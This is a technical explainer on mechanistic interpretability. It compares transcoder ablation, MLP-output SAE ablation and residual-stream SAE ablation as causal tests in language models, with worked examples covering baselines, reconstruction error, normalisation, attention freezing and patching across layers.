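# Transcoder ablation and residual-stream autoencoder ablation as causal tests of model behaviour

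## The residual stream, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Transcoder ablation and residual-stream autoencoder ablation are two experiments in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's internals how it computes its answers. Both test what causes a language model to behave as it does. While the model runs, a researcher removes a *feature*, a learned unit that represents some pattern in the model's internal activity, and checks whether the output changes. Transcoder features represent what one component of the network adds at one point, while the features of a residual-stream autoencoder represent everything the network holds at that point, whichever component put it there.

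### The residual stream

GPT-type language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. These vectors then go through a stack of numbered blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Researchers usually use "layer 10" to mean block 10.

An attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one token position to another. An MLP layer works on each position separately. In the simplest design, it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the MLP's neurons. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final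 position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how probable each token is as the next one.

Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it works on. Each one adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the *residual stream*. It does no processing of its own; every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The output that a single attention or MLP layer adds is that layer's *write*. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the two updates at layer $l$ and token position $t$ as

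$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

Here $h$ runs over the attention heads, and $1{:}t$ means that a head at position $t$ has access to that position and all the ones before it. The first line is the attention update and the second the MLP update. (The Pythia models, which turn up often in this literature, run the two in parallel: the MLP takes $x_{\text{pre}}$ as its input instead of $x_{\text{mid}}$. Both still add to the stream.) If one substitutes each line into the next, all the way down the stack, the stream at any depth comes out as a plain sum:

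$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = \text{embedding} + \text{all attention writes up to layer } l + \text{all MLP writes up to layer } l$$

Because the residual stream is a sum, information that a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, so information present at layer 20 may have been written at layer 3. Elhage and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which suggests that these neurons remove old information from the stream. The stream also has too few dimensions to keep every neuron's output separate. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

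### From neurons to sparse features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units to study, though researchers long used them that way. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Its activity reveals little about what the model is doing, and switching it off disturbs several things at once. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less suitable as units because they are arbitrary. One could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before.

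The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, an idea that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed using very small networks, such as one that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature is rarely active, a network can give every feature its own direction even if there are more features than dimensions. These directions overlap, so reading one feature picks up some interference from the others, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. A neuron contributes to many of these directions, so it looks incoherent when examined alone.

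Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that this happens when the feature directions are perfectly separate but do not line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues give another example without superposition, in which there is a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

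Whatever the cause, the remedy was to learn a better set of units from the model's activity instead of using its neurons. This method approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned collection, called a dictionary, and allows only a few nonzero weights on any given input. This limit makes the problem solvable, because many combinations of 10,000 directions add up to the same 500-dimensional vector, but few of them use only a handful of directions. Bricken and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input using only a few active hidden units at a time. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the 512 neuron activations in a one-layer model.

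### Three dictionaries side by side

The SAE of that first experiment decomposed the neurons inside the MLP. Later dictionaries mostly work on vectors of the residual stream's own size, and three of them concern us here. All three have the same two-part form. Write $u$ for the vector the dictionary reads. Then

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,u + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

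The first equation is the encoder. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the *activation* of one feature. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the *decoder direction* of one feature. The output is a constant vector plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders differ in their inputs and in the outputs they must produce. For one layer and one token position, let $x = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}$ be the MLP's input, $y = \text{MLP}^{(l)}(x)$ the output it adds to the residual stream, and $r = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)}$ the residual stream just after that addition.

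| Dictionary | Reads | Must reproduce | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual SAE | $r$ | $r$ | $\lVert r - \text{SAE}(r)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z(r)\rVert_1$ |
| MLP-output SAE | $y$ | $y$ | $\lVert y - \text{SAE}(y)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z(y)\rVert_1$ |
| Transcoder | $x$ | $y$ | $\lVert y - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$ |

The first term of each loss penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Newer dictionaries use different activation functions or penalties, but the table's second and third columns stay the same. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and penalises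 the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. Other dictionaries keep only the $K$ largest activations.

No dictionary reproduces its target perfectly. The target minus the dictionary's output is the *reconstruction error*. This error matters in ablation because a researcher can accidentally remove it along with the feature.

In an ordinary transformer $r = x + y$, so the residual SAE receives the MLP's output mixed with everything written earlier, and its training doesn't require it to separate the two. If an attention layer at layer 4 writes "the subject is plural" into the stream and no later layer erases it, a residual SAE at layer 10 may well have a feature for that fact. The layer-10 transcoder will have a feature that fires on it only if the layer-10 MLP uses it, and that feature's decoder direction will represent what the MLP adds in response. *Jacobian Sparse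 Autoencoders* (2025) describes an active transcoder feature as meaning "there is computation in the MLP related to [concept]", which seems about right.

An MLP-output SAE is easy to confuse with a transcoder because both have the same target, $y$. The SAE reconstructs $y$ from $y$ itself, whereas the transcoder predicts it from the MLP's input, $x$. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing an SAE as decomposing the MLP's output and a transcoder as approximating the whole mapping from input to output. A transcoder feature can therefore detect one thing and write another. In GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which should continue with a later year. They found transcoder features in layer 10 that activate on years within a certain range and raise the scores of the years that follow.

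The evidence is mixed on whether the transcoder's harder task makes it less accurate. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a suite of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, transcoders worsened the model's predictions more than MLP-output SAEs of equal sparsity when their outputs replaced the real MLP output. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders equal or better on all three models they tried. However, they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, and they say that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders.

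Two variants of the transcoder recur in later experiments. A *skip transcoder* adds a linear term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, to the output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this improves the approximation without making the features less interpretable. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines a *cross-layer transcoder* as one in which each feature takes the MLP input at one layer as its input and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

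### Where transcoders came from

Researchers had the idea of a transcoder at least twice before anyone pursued it. Marks and Mueller mention "MLP stretchers", wide sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input, in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, a release of code and dictionaries that others date to 2023. Marks and Mueller credit the suggestion to Max Li and say that the results "seemed decent" but that they dropped it. Then a short note in Anthropic's January *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed training a sparse model to predict activations at a later point in the network from those at an earlier one. One of its three versions predicted the MLP's output from the residual stream before the MLP. The features looked interpretable, though the researchers could not yet say whether they were better or worse than those of an ordinary SAE.

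Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed the method later in 2024, and most later work takes the name "transcoder" and the definition from them. They wanted to trace how features in one layer cause features in another. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the link between an early feature and a late one runs through thousands of neurons and changes with every input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an early feature to a later one at the same position is the early feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder vector, and this dot product is fixed after training. To check whether the features were interpretable, they shuffled 50 from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's inputs and judged them blind. 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's seemed interpretable.

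Later work gives some reason to doubt that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) finds that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, and that in late layers these copies account for about half of all feature activity.

### Ablation, and why correlation is not enough

A feature that fires on sentences with plural subjects may have no effect on whether the model produces "is" or "are". The words in the prompt could separately cause the feature to fire and the model to produce "are". A researcher who only observed the model running could not distinguish this from a case where the model uses the feature to select the verb.

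In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to tell people's professions from short biographies, using data in which gender predicts profession perfectly. Features for gender and features for profession therefore both track the right answer. Observing the classifier on those biographies cannot show which features it relies on, and it may well rely on both.

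Ablation settles such questions by experiment. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, forces the feature's activation to some *baseline value*, lets the rest of the computation proceed from there, and compares the result with the untouched run. If $m$ is a number that measures the behaviour and $a$ the feature's activation, the effect of setting $a$ to zero on input $x$ is

$$m(x \mid do(a=0)) - m(x)$$

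where $do$ marks a value that the experimenter imposes, as opposed to one that the model arrived at. For the prompt "The teacher", $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Marks and colleagues call the difference an indirect effect, because it measures influence that passes through $a$. It takes in everything that the change sets off in later components, so it is also the *total effect* of the ablation.

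An ablation can set a feature to zero, to its average activation over a dataset, or to its value on a control prompt such as "The teachers". Setting it to zero tests what happens without the feature, while using the control value tests what happens when the feature is as active as it would be for a different subject.

In the subject-verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues studied, ablating a few SAE features destroyed the model's performance. Doing the same damage required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma 2 2B. We could not have learned this from a readable label, because, as Shi and colleagues stress, the network need not use a feature that we can describe well in words. They reserve stronger claims for work that intervenes on the feature and measures the effect on behaviour.

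An ablation tests only the effect of what it removes. Ablating a residual SAE feature removes its contribution from the residual stream, and that contribution may come from a dozen earlier layers. Ablating a transcoder feature changes the output of one MLP. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, decodes the change in feature activations and adds it to that output while the model runs. Ablating an SAE feature and a transcoder feature can therefore have different effects, even if they have the same label and are at the same layer.

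## What each ablation removes

Both ablations subtract some amount of one decoder direction from the residual stream just after a layer's MLP has added its output. They differ in which direction they subtract and how much of it.

### Three formulas

As before, let $x$ be the stream as it enters the MLP, $y$ the MLP's output, and $r = x + y$ the stream after the addition. A residual SAE splits $r$ into a constant, one contribution per feature and the reconstruction error $e$:

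$$r = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i(r)\,d_i + e$$

Here $z_i(r)$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction. To ablate feature $k$, a researcher changes its activation to a baseline value $c$ and leaves every other term alone, including $e$. The new vector is then

$$r' = r - \left(z_k(r) - c\right) d_k$$

This is an error-preserving ablation, since whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the stream. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses it with $c = 0$ to remove whole sets of features that are more active in more story-like text. It sums the contributions of all the features in a set and subtracts the sum at each token position.

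For a transcoder, the same reasoning applies to $y$. Changing one activation turns $y$ into $y - (z_k(x) - c)\,d_k$. Adding $x$ back gives an edit to $r$ again. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives it as $\Delta = (T - F) \times W_{\text{decoder}}$, where $F$ is the feature's current activation and $T$ the target, and adds $\Delta$ to the MLP's output. An SAE trained on the MLP's output fits the same mould, so the three ablations line up as follows:

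$$\begin{aligned}
\text{residual SAE:}\qquad & r' = r - \left(z(r) - c\right) d \\
\text{MLP-output SAE:}\qquad & r' = r - \left(z(y) - c\right) d \\
\text{transcoder:}\qquad & r' = r - \left(z(x) - c\right) d
\end{aligned}$$

Each dictionary has its own features and directions, but otherwise only the vector in the bracket changes. The residual SAE's activation therefore measures all of the content present, the MLP-output SAE's measures what this MLP has just added, and the transcoder's predicts what the MLP will add. (In parallel models such as Pythia, $r$ also contains the same layer's attention write, but the subtraction is unchanged.)

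Ablating a feature in an MLP-output SAE leaves contributions from earlier layers in place, as transcoder ablation does. But this SAE encodes the same vector that the ablation edits, as a residual-stream SAE does, so it can't miss part of the MLP's output because of a bad prediction. Transcoder ablation can miss part of the output this way. If the MLP adds 2 units of some direction and the transcoder predicts 1.5, ablation removes 1.5 units and leaves 0.5 in the reconstruction error.

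However, the MLP-output SAE has no access to the input that caused the MLP's output. If the MLP promotes the word "night" both in rhymes and after "good", the SAE may well have one "night" feature covering both cases, while a transcoder can have a separate feature for each. Ablating one of the transcoder's features would then test one of the two mechanisms.

Each of these edits subtracts only what the dictionary attributes to one feature. Some of the stream's component along that feature's direction $d$ can remain, because other features' decoder directions may overlap with $d$. If another active feature has activation 10 and a unit-length decoder direction whose cosine with $d$ is 0.3, then 3 units along $d$ remain after the ablation. Projecting $d$ out of the stream would remove those 3 units too, but that is a different and less selective experiment.

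### One layer, three cases

The results of these ablations can differ widely, as a small example shows. Let $A$ and $B$ be perpendicular unit vectors, each representing a concept, and suppose that none of the dictionaries has any reconstruction error. In every case, the MLP receives the input $x = 6A$, and the baseline value is zero. A neuron later in the model fires only if the residual stream contains at least 5 units of $A$.

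*The MLP amplifies.* The MLP responds to $A$ by adding 2 more units of it, which brings the stream to $8A$. The residual SAE's feature for $A$ has activation 8, and ablating it leaves no $A$, so the later neuron switches off. The transcoder's feature has activation 2, and ablating it leaves $6A$, which is still enough for the neuron to fire. A researcher with only the residual SAE would correctly conclude that the model uses $A$, and one with only the transcoder would correctly find that removing the MLP's contribution has no effect.

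Amplification of this kind seems to be common. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace which features activate which others on single prompts. With ordinary per-layer transcoders, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produces a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. They connect this with the residual stream's norm, which grows with depth in many models. Layers normalise the stream before using it, so old information fades relative to new information unless later layers reinforce it. Ablating a single feature in such a path removes one of these reinforcements.

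*The MLP reads one concept and writes another.* Here the MLP responds to $A$ by adding 2 units of $B$, much as the layer-10 features in GPT-2 small respond to one year by promoting later ones. The stream becomes $6A + 2B$. Ablating either the transcoder feature or the residual SAE's feature for $B$ removes $2B$. But the transcoder feature fires on texts about $A$, so a researcher who labels features by the texts on which they fire may call it "$A$" and compare it with the residual SAE's feature for $A$. Ablating the residual SAE's feature for $A$ switches off the later neuron but leaves $2B$, because the MLP has already added it. To find out whether $A$ is needed for $B$, the researcher has to ablate $A$ before the MLP, for instance with a residual SAE at the previous layer.

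If another 3 units of $B$ had arrived from elsewhere, the residual SAE's feature for $B$ would have activation 5, while the transcoder's would still have activation 2. The two ablations would then remove different amounts along the same direction, as they do under amplification.

*The MLP cancels $A$.* This time the MLP adds $-6A$, leaving no $A$ in the stream after the layer. The neurons Elhage and colleagues found with nearly opposite input and output weights may do this. The residual SAE's feature for $A$ has activation 0, so there is nothing to ablate. The transcoder has a feature with activation 6 and decoder direction $-A$. Ablating it puts $6A$ back, and the later neuron, which was inactive in the original run, starts firing.

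| What the MLP does | Stream after the layer | After residual SAE ablation | After MLP-output SAE ablation | After transcoder ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $2A$ | $8A$ | $0$ | $6A$ | $6A$ |
| Reads $A$, adds $2B$ | $6A + 2B$ | $6A$ (feature for $B$) or $2B$ (feature for $A$) | $6A$ | $6A$ |
| Adds $-6A$ | $0$ | $0$ (no active feature) | $6A$ | $6A$ |

The last column is the same throughout because the MLP has only one active feature here, so ablating it restores the residual stream to its value before the MLP. A real MLP has many active features, and ablating one removes only part of what the MLP adds to the stream.

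Partial cancellation is the awkward case in practice because the two ablations push the later neuron in opposite directions, even though both are called "removing the $A$ feature at this layer". If the MLP adds $-4A$ to a stream containing $6A$, the stream ends up at $2A$. Residual SAE ablation takes that to zero, while transcoder ablation takes it to $6A$.

### Keeping or discarding the reconstruction error

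The formulas above keep the reconstruction error. A simpler piece of code would run the SAE, set one activation to zero, and hand the decoder's output to the rest of the model. The stream then becomes

$$r' = r - z_k(r)\,d_k - e$$

and any change in behaviour could come from the missing feature or from the missing error. The error can easily be the larger of the two. In Ameisen and colleagues' biggest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 21.7%, with 235 features active.

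A researcher who uses the full reconstruction can compare the ablated run with a run on the reconstruction with every feature intact. Both runs omit the error, so the difference between them is due to the ablated feature. But without the error, the model may already perform the task worse before the feature is ablated. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the original vector avoids this problem and takes no more compute. The contents of the error bear on a separate question, whether the features match the model's own computation.

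### The baseline value

Zero is a natural baseline for a sparse feature because the feature is zero on most tokens. For the same reason, its mean over ordinary text is often close to zero. For example, a feature that fires on one token in a hundred, with activation 8, has a mean of 0.08. The mean can be far from zero when researchers take it over the task's own prompts. If the feature fires on all of them with an average of 7.5, mean ablation removes only the variation from prompt to prompt, and a behaviour that only needs the feature to be active will survive.

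A control run supplies a baseline that fits the comparison a researcher has in mind. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers add a vector for some concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. To ablate a transcoder feature, they set it to its value in a run without the injection. (What they found belongs with the other experiments on behaviour.)

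Ablating a feature by setting it to its control value can increase its activation. Some of the ablated features promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. The injection suppresses them, so their control value is higher than their current value, $T - F$ is positive, and "ablating" them adds their decoder directions to the residual stream. This is the right edit for testing whether the suppression matters, whereas setting the features to zero would have suppressed them further. Comparing ablation results across papers therefore requires checking which edit each paper made, because "ablated" can mean removed in one and restored in another.

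Ameisen and colleagues go beyond zero in the other direction. In most of their inhibition experiments they set each feature to the negative of its original activation, that is, they multiply it by $-1$. In general, multiplying an activation $z$ by a factor $M$ subtracts $(1 - M)\,z$ units of the decoder direction:

| Factor $M$ | Units subtracted when $z = 2$ | Left of $8A$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 2 | $6A$ |
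| $-1$ | 4 | $4A$ |
| $-3$ | 8 | $0$ |

In the amplification case, the later neuron needs 5 units of $A$ to activate. Setting the transcoder feature to zero has no effect on the neuron, but reversing the feature's sign switches the neuron off.

Their reason is that they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's predictions noticeably. They suspect that the features do play the expected roles but that the interventions capture each mechanism only incompletely. This fits another observation in the paper, that several features on a prompt often do nearly the same job, so each is only a partial contributor. The researchers group such features into "supernodes", and the strength required depends on the size of the group. On a prompt that the model completes with the acronym "DAG", the group for "say a word with A in second place" contains a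 single feature, while a similar group for D has six. Multiplying the single feature by $-1$ barely affected the output, but multiplying it by $-5$ changed it noticeably.

Other researchers choose the factor by trial. When Qwen 3 models complete rhyming couplets, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* multiplies the features for the original rhyme by $-3$ and those for a substitute rhyme by 7, both values found by manual search.

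Reversing the sign compensates for features that the researcher has missed, but the experiment then shows what the model does when the MLP pushes against the concept, rather than what it does without the feature. In the case where the MLP reads $A$ and writes $B$, a factor of $-3$ turns $6A + 2B$ into $6A - 6B$, and the model may never produce a stream like that on its own.

Haiku answers "36+59=" with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, it confidently answered 98, which suggests that the model handles the last digit separately from the rough size of the sum. The exact digits probably don't mean much, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against relying on them. Keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to 9 would give 98, but the same logic predicts 92 when the features for a number ending in 9 are reversed, and Haiku answered 91.

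### Token positions and normalisation

Attention copies information between token positions, so the effect of an ablation depends on the token position and layer as well as on what is ablated. Suppose a person's name appears early in a prompt, and attention at layer 15 copies a fact about that person from the name to the last token. Ablating the fact at the last token in layer 10 removes nothing because the fact isn't there yet, and ablating it at the name in layer 20 is too late to prevent the copy.

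The experiments described so far make quite different choices. In the introspection study, the researchers intervene at the last token of the prompt unless they say otherwise. In the rhyming study, they intervene at the end of the couplet's first line, where the rhyme features sit. Liu and colleagues ablate at every position, including each token that the model generates, with one exception. They leave out the special token that opens every sequence. Many attention heads direct attention to this token when they have nothing in particular to copy, and its activations are unusually large. An ablation there, they argue, would mainly measure the damage to this parking place. (GPT-2 has no such opening token, so they put its end-of-text marker at the front instead.)

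Gemma models normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so it also matters where the edit is made. The operation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies learned scaling factors. An edit made before this division also changes the size of everything else the MLP writes. For example, suppose a two-dimensional output has 3 units of $A$ and 4 of $B$, which gives a root mean square of about 3.54. Leaving out the learned factors, RMSNorm turns this output into $0.85A + 1.13B$. If $A$ is removed before the division, the root mean square falls to 2.83 and the output becomes $1.41B$, so the write to $B$ grows by a quarter even though the edit was meant to remove only $A$. In the introspection study, the researchers avoid this by adding $\Delta$ after the RMSNorm and before the addition to the stream. They also scale each decoder direction to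 length one, so that the change in activation equals the length of the added vector.

Even an edit in the right place has some side effect of this kind, because every later layer normalises the stream before using it. Suppose the stream is $8A + 6B$, which has length 10, so that $B$ has a coefficient of 0.6 after the stream is scaled to length one. Removing all of $A$, as residual SAE ablation does, raises this coefficient to 1. Removing only 2 units of $A$, as transcoder ablation does, raises it to 0.71. Ablating a feature that accounts for much of the stream's length can therefore change behaviour partly by scaling up everything else. This effect is larger for residual SAE ablation than for transcoder ablation when the SAE ablation removes more.

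### Which model, and what stays fixed

Researchers can make the same edit in the original model or in a replacement model. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use a replacement model in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They train a transcoder for each of the 34 MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both images and text, and replace all the MLPs with these transcoders. They then change feature activations in the replacement model. They record each layer's reconstruction error separately in their diagrams of the computation, but do not add it back when they run the replacement model. Every layer's output is therefore missing this error even before they ablate a feature.

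In a replacement model, every MLP step after the ablation consists of features, so a researcher can trace the ablation's effects through them. But the replacement model may not reproduce the behaviour being tested. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

They therefore also build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the reconstruction errors recorded on that prompt and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their recorded values. Without any changes, its output matches the original model's exactly. After an ablation it may no longer match, because the recorded errors stay constant, while the computation they stand in for might have changed in the original model. So they use the local replacement model to form hypotheses and carry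 out the ablations in the original.

Those ablations still fix the attention patterns. An attention pattern is the set of weights, computed by a head from the residual stream, that determines how much each position copies from each earlier one. Removing a feature can normally change both what a head copies and where it copies from, but if the pattern is frozen, only the content can change. Freezing the patterns makes the results easier to trace, because the influence of one feature on the next is then a fixed linear function (apart from the feature's own threshold), but it excludes the part of the total effect that comes from changes in the patterns.

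Freezing attention patterns during an ablation hides the ablated feature's effect on where heads attend, which is sometimes the effect of interest. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model continues with "Sally". A head attends to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word. If a researcher ablates whatever marks "Sally" as the word that followed "Aunt" but freezes the attention patterns, the head still copies from the same place and the ablation appears to do nothing. Similarly, the Qwen models in the rhyming study have features that fire near the end of a line of verse and cause heads to attend to the end of the previous line. An experiment with frozen attention would not detect that role.

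Freezing also makes some positive results nearly automatic. If feature 1 has a direct linear connection to feature 2 and the attention patterns are fixed, inhibiting feature 1 must change the input to feature 2 by the predicted amount. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the informative part of such an experiment is how the features that feature 2 affects and the output change.

### Features that write to many layers

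A feature of an ordinary transcoder contributes to one MLP output, so the formula at the start of this section covers it. A feature of a cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder direction for its own layer and for every later one, so ablating it means removing several contributions. Simply subtracting each contribution at its layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a feature writes $2A$ to the output of layer 2 and $3A$ to the output of layer 3, and that in the original model the layer-3 MLP adds its $3A$ because of the $2A$ it receives from layer 2. If a researcher subtracts $2A$ at layer 2, the layer-3 MLP receives no $A$ and adds none. If the researcher then subtracts the feature's $3A$ at layer 3 as well, the stream ends up at $-3A$. The ablation has removed $8A$, although the feature contributed only $5A$.

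If the layer-3 MLP had added its $3A$ for an independent reason, subtracting at both layers would have been correct. The decoder directions are the same in both cases, so a researcher cannot use them to tell the cases apart. The surplus can build up across many layers.

Residual SAEs have the same problem when ablated at several layers. Eight units of $A$ at layer 10 are still in the stream at layer 11 unless something has removed them, so subtracting the activations recorded in an unablated run at both layers removes 16. This is easy to fix for residual SAEs by recomputing the layer 11 activation from the edited stream.

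For cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues' main remedy is *constrained patching*:

1. Run the model untouched, and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the feature's activation.
2. Choose a range of layers in which to intervene.
3. For each layer in the range, take the recorded MLP output and change only the chosen feature's contribution to it, for example by removing it or reversing its sign.
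4. Run the model with the MLP outputs in the range held at these precomputed values, so that they cannot respond to the edit.
5. Let the MLPs after the range compute as usual.

In the example, the recorded outputs for layers 2 and 3 are $2A$ and $3A$. Removing the feature makes both zero and leaves no $A$ in the stream, regardless of why layer 3 wrote to it.

Under constrained patching, nothing else in the range can respond to the ablation. Suppose another feature at layer 3 turns $A$ into one unit of $B$. Constrained patching over layers 2 and 3 leaves that $B$ in place even though the $A$ that produced it is gone. Widening the range therefore removes more of the feature's own writes but hides more of the effects of removing them. If the range runs to the last layer, every affected MLP output is fixed, so the experiment no longer tests how the model's MLPs respond.

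On the acronym prompt, for instance, the features for the word "Analytics" affect the output mainly through groups of "say this letter" features from layer 13 onwards. Ameisen and colleagues expect the effect of inhibiting the "Analytics" features to level off as the end of the layer range approaches layer 13, then shrink. No single range gives the whole effect of a feature. For each group of features on this prompt, they report the range that suppresses the output most, so each effect size is the largest among the ranges they tried.

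*Iterative patching* lets the consequences through by recomputing features inside the range:

1. Change the chosen feature's activation at its own layer.
2. Use its decoder directions to work out the new state of the stream at the next layer.
3. Recompute the features that read from that state. Some will fall, and some that were silent may start to fire.
4. Repeat up to the end of the range.
5. Put the resulting stream back into the original model and let it continue from there.

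In the example, the feature that turns $A$ into $B$ now receives no $A$ and stops firing, so $B$ disappears too. But inside the range, the cross-layer transcoder computes these responses in place of the original MLPs. Each round of encoding and decoding adds some error to the input of the next, so errors can cascade. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching to check a proposed link between two features because it changes less at once.

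## What a change in behaviour shows

If ablating a feature changes the model's answer, the answer must have depended on the vector that the ablation removed. What else a researcher can conclude depends on which vector that was and how freely the rest of the model could respond.

### Total effect and direct effect

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) bases its survey of causal methods on a definition by the philosopher David Lewis. An event E causally depends on an event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. When a feature is active and the model gives its usual answer, the first condition already holds. Ablation tests the second by checking whether the model still gives that answer when the feature is removed.

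A *mediator* is anything on a causal chain between input and output, such as a feature. Mueller and colleagues measure a mediator's importance by its indirect effect, the difference between an untouched run and an ablated one. Marks and colleagues use the same measure but subtract in the opposite order, so a feature that supports a behaviour gets a positive number from Mueller and colleagues and a negative one from Marks and colleagues. Both papers' measures give a total effect.

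The direct effect of ablating a feature is the part of its effect on the output that passes through no other feature. Suppose feature P has activation 2 and adds 0.5 to the score of the word "an" for each unit of activation. P also raises the activation of a later feature Q, which adds 1 to the same score per unit. Q has activation 4 in the normal run and activation 1 when P is ablated. Ablating P then lowers the score by 1 directly and by 3 through Q, for a total effect of 4. Ablating P while holding Q at 4 lowers the score by 1, the direct effect.

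The division between direct and indirect effects suits transcoders better than residual SAEs. What a transcoder feature writes to the residual stream can reach the output without any later MLP responding to it, and it can also activate later features. With a residual SAE at every layer, a layer-5 feature can affect the output only through the residual stream at layer 6, so all of its influence passes through layer-6 features or the layer-6 SAE's reconstruction error, and almost none of it counts as direct.

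### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is *necessary* for a behaviour on some input if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. A set of features is *sufficient* if removing everything else leaves the behaviour intact. Ablating a single feature tests only necessity, and a necessary feature may be far from sufficient. For example, removing a feature for "a verb comes next" might well stop a model from producing "have", but that feature alone could not make the model prefer "have" to "has".

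*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* describes both tests on the same features. It places a residual SAE at every layer of GPT-2 small, fixes a prompt, zeroes one feature at a time and records how the next layer's SAE features respond. The strongest responses link features into paths through many layers. On the prompt "Copyright (C", one path consists of features that fire inside parentheses, two of features for words beginning with C, and one of features for acronyms.

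To test a path, the author removed all its features at once on a new prompt that matched what they appeared to represent. As a control, the author removed feature 0 from each of the same layers. The table gives the results for three of the paths, with falls in percentage points.

| Path | Prompt | Likeliest next token | Fall without the path | Fall in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with" | ")", 42.2% | 42.2 | 3.0 |
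| Words in C | "According to a new report from C" | "NET", 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI", 99.9% | 80.7 | 1.5 |

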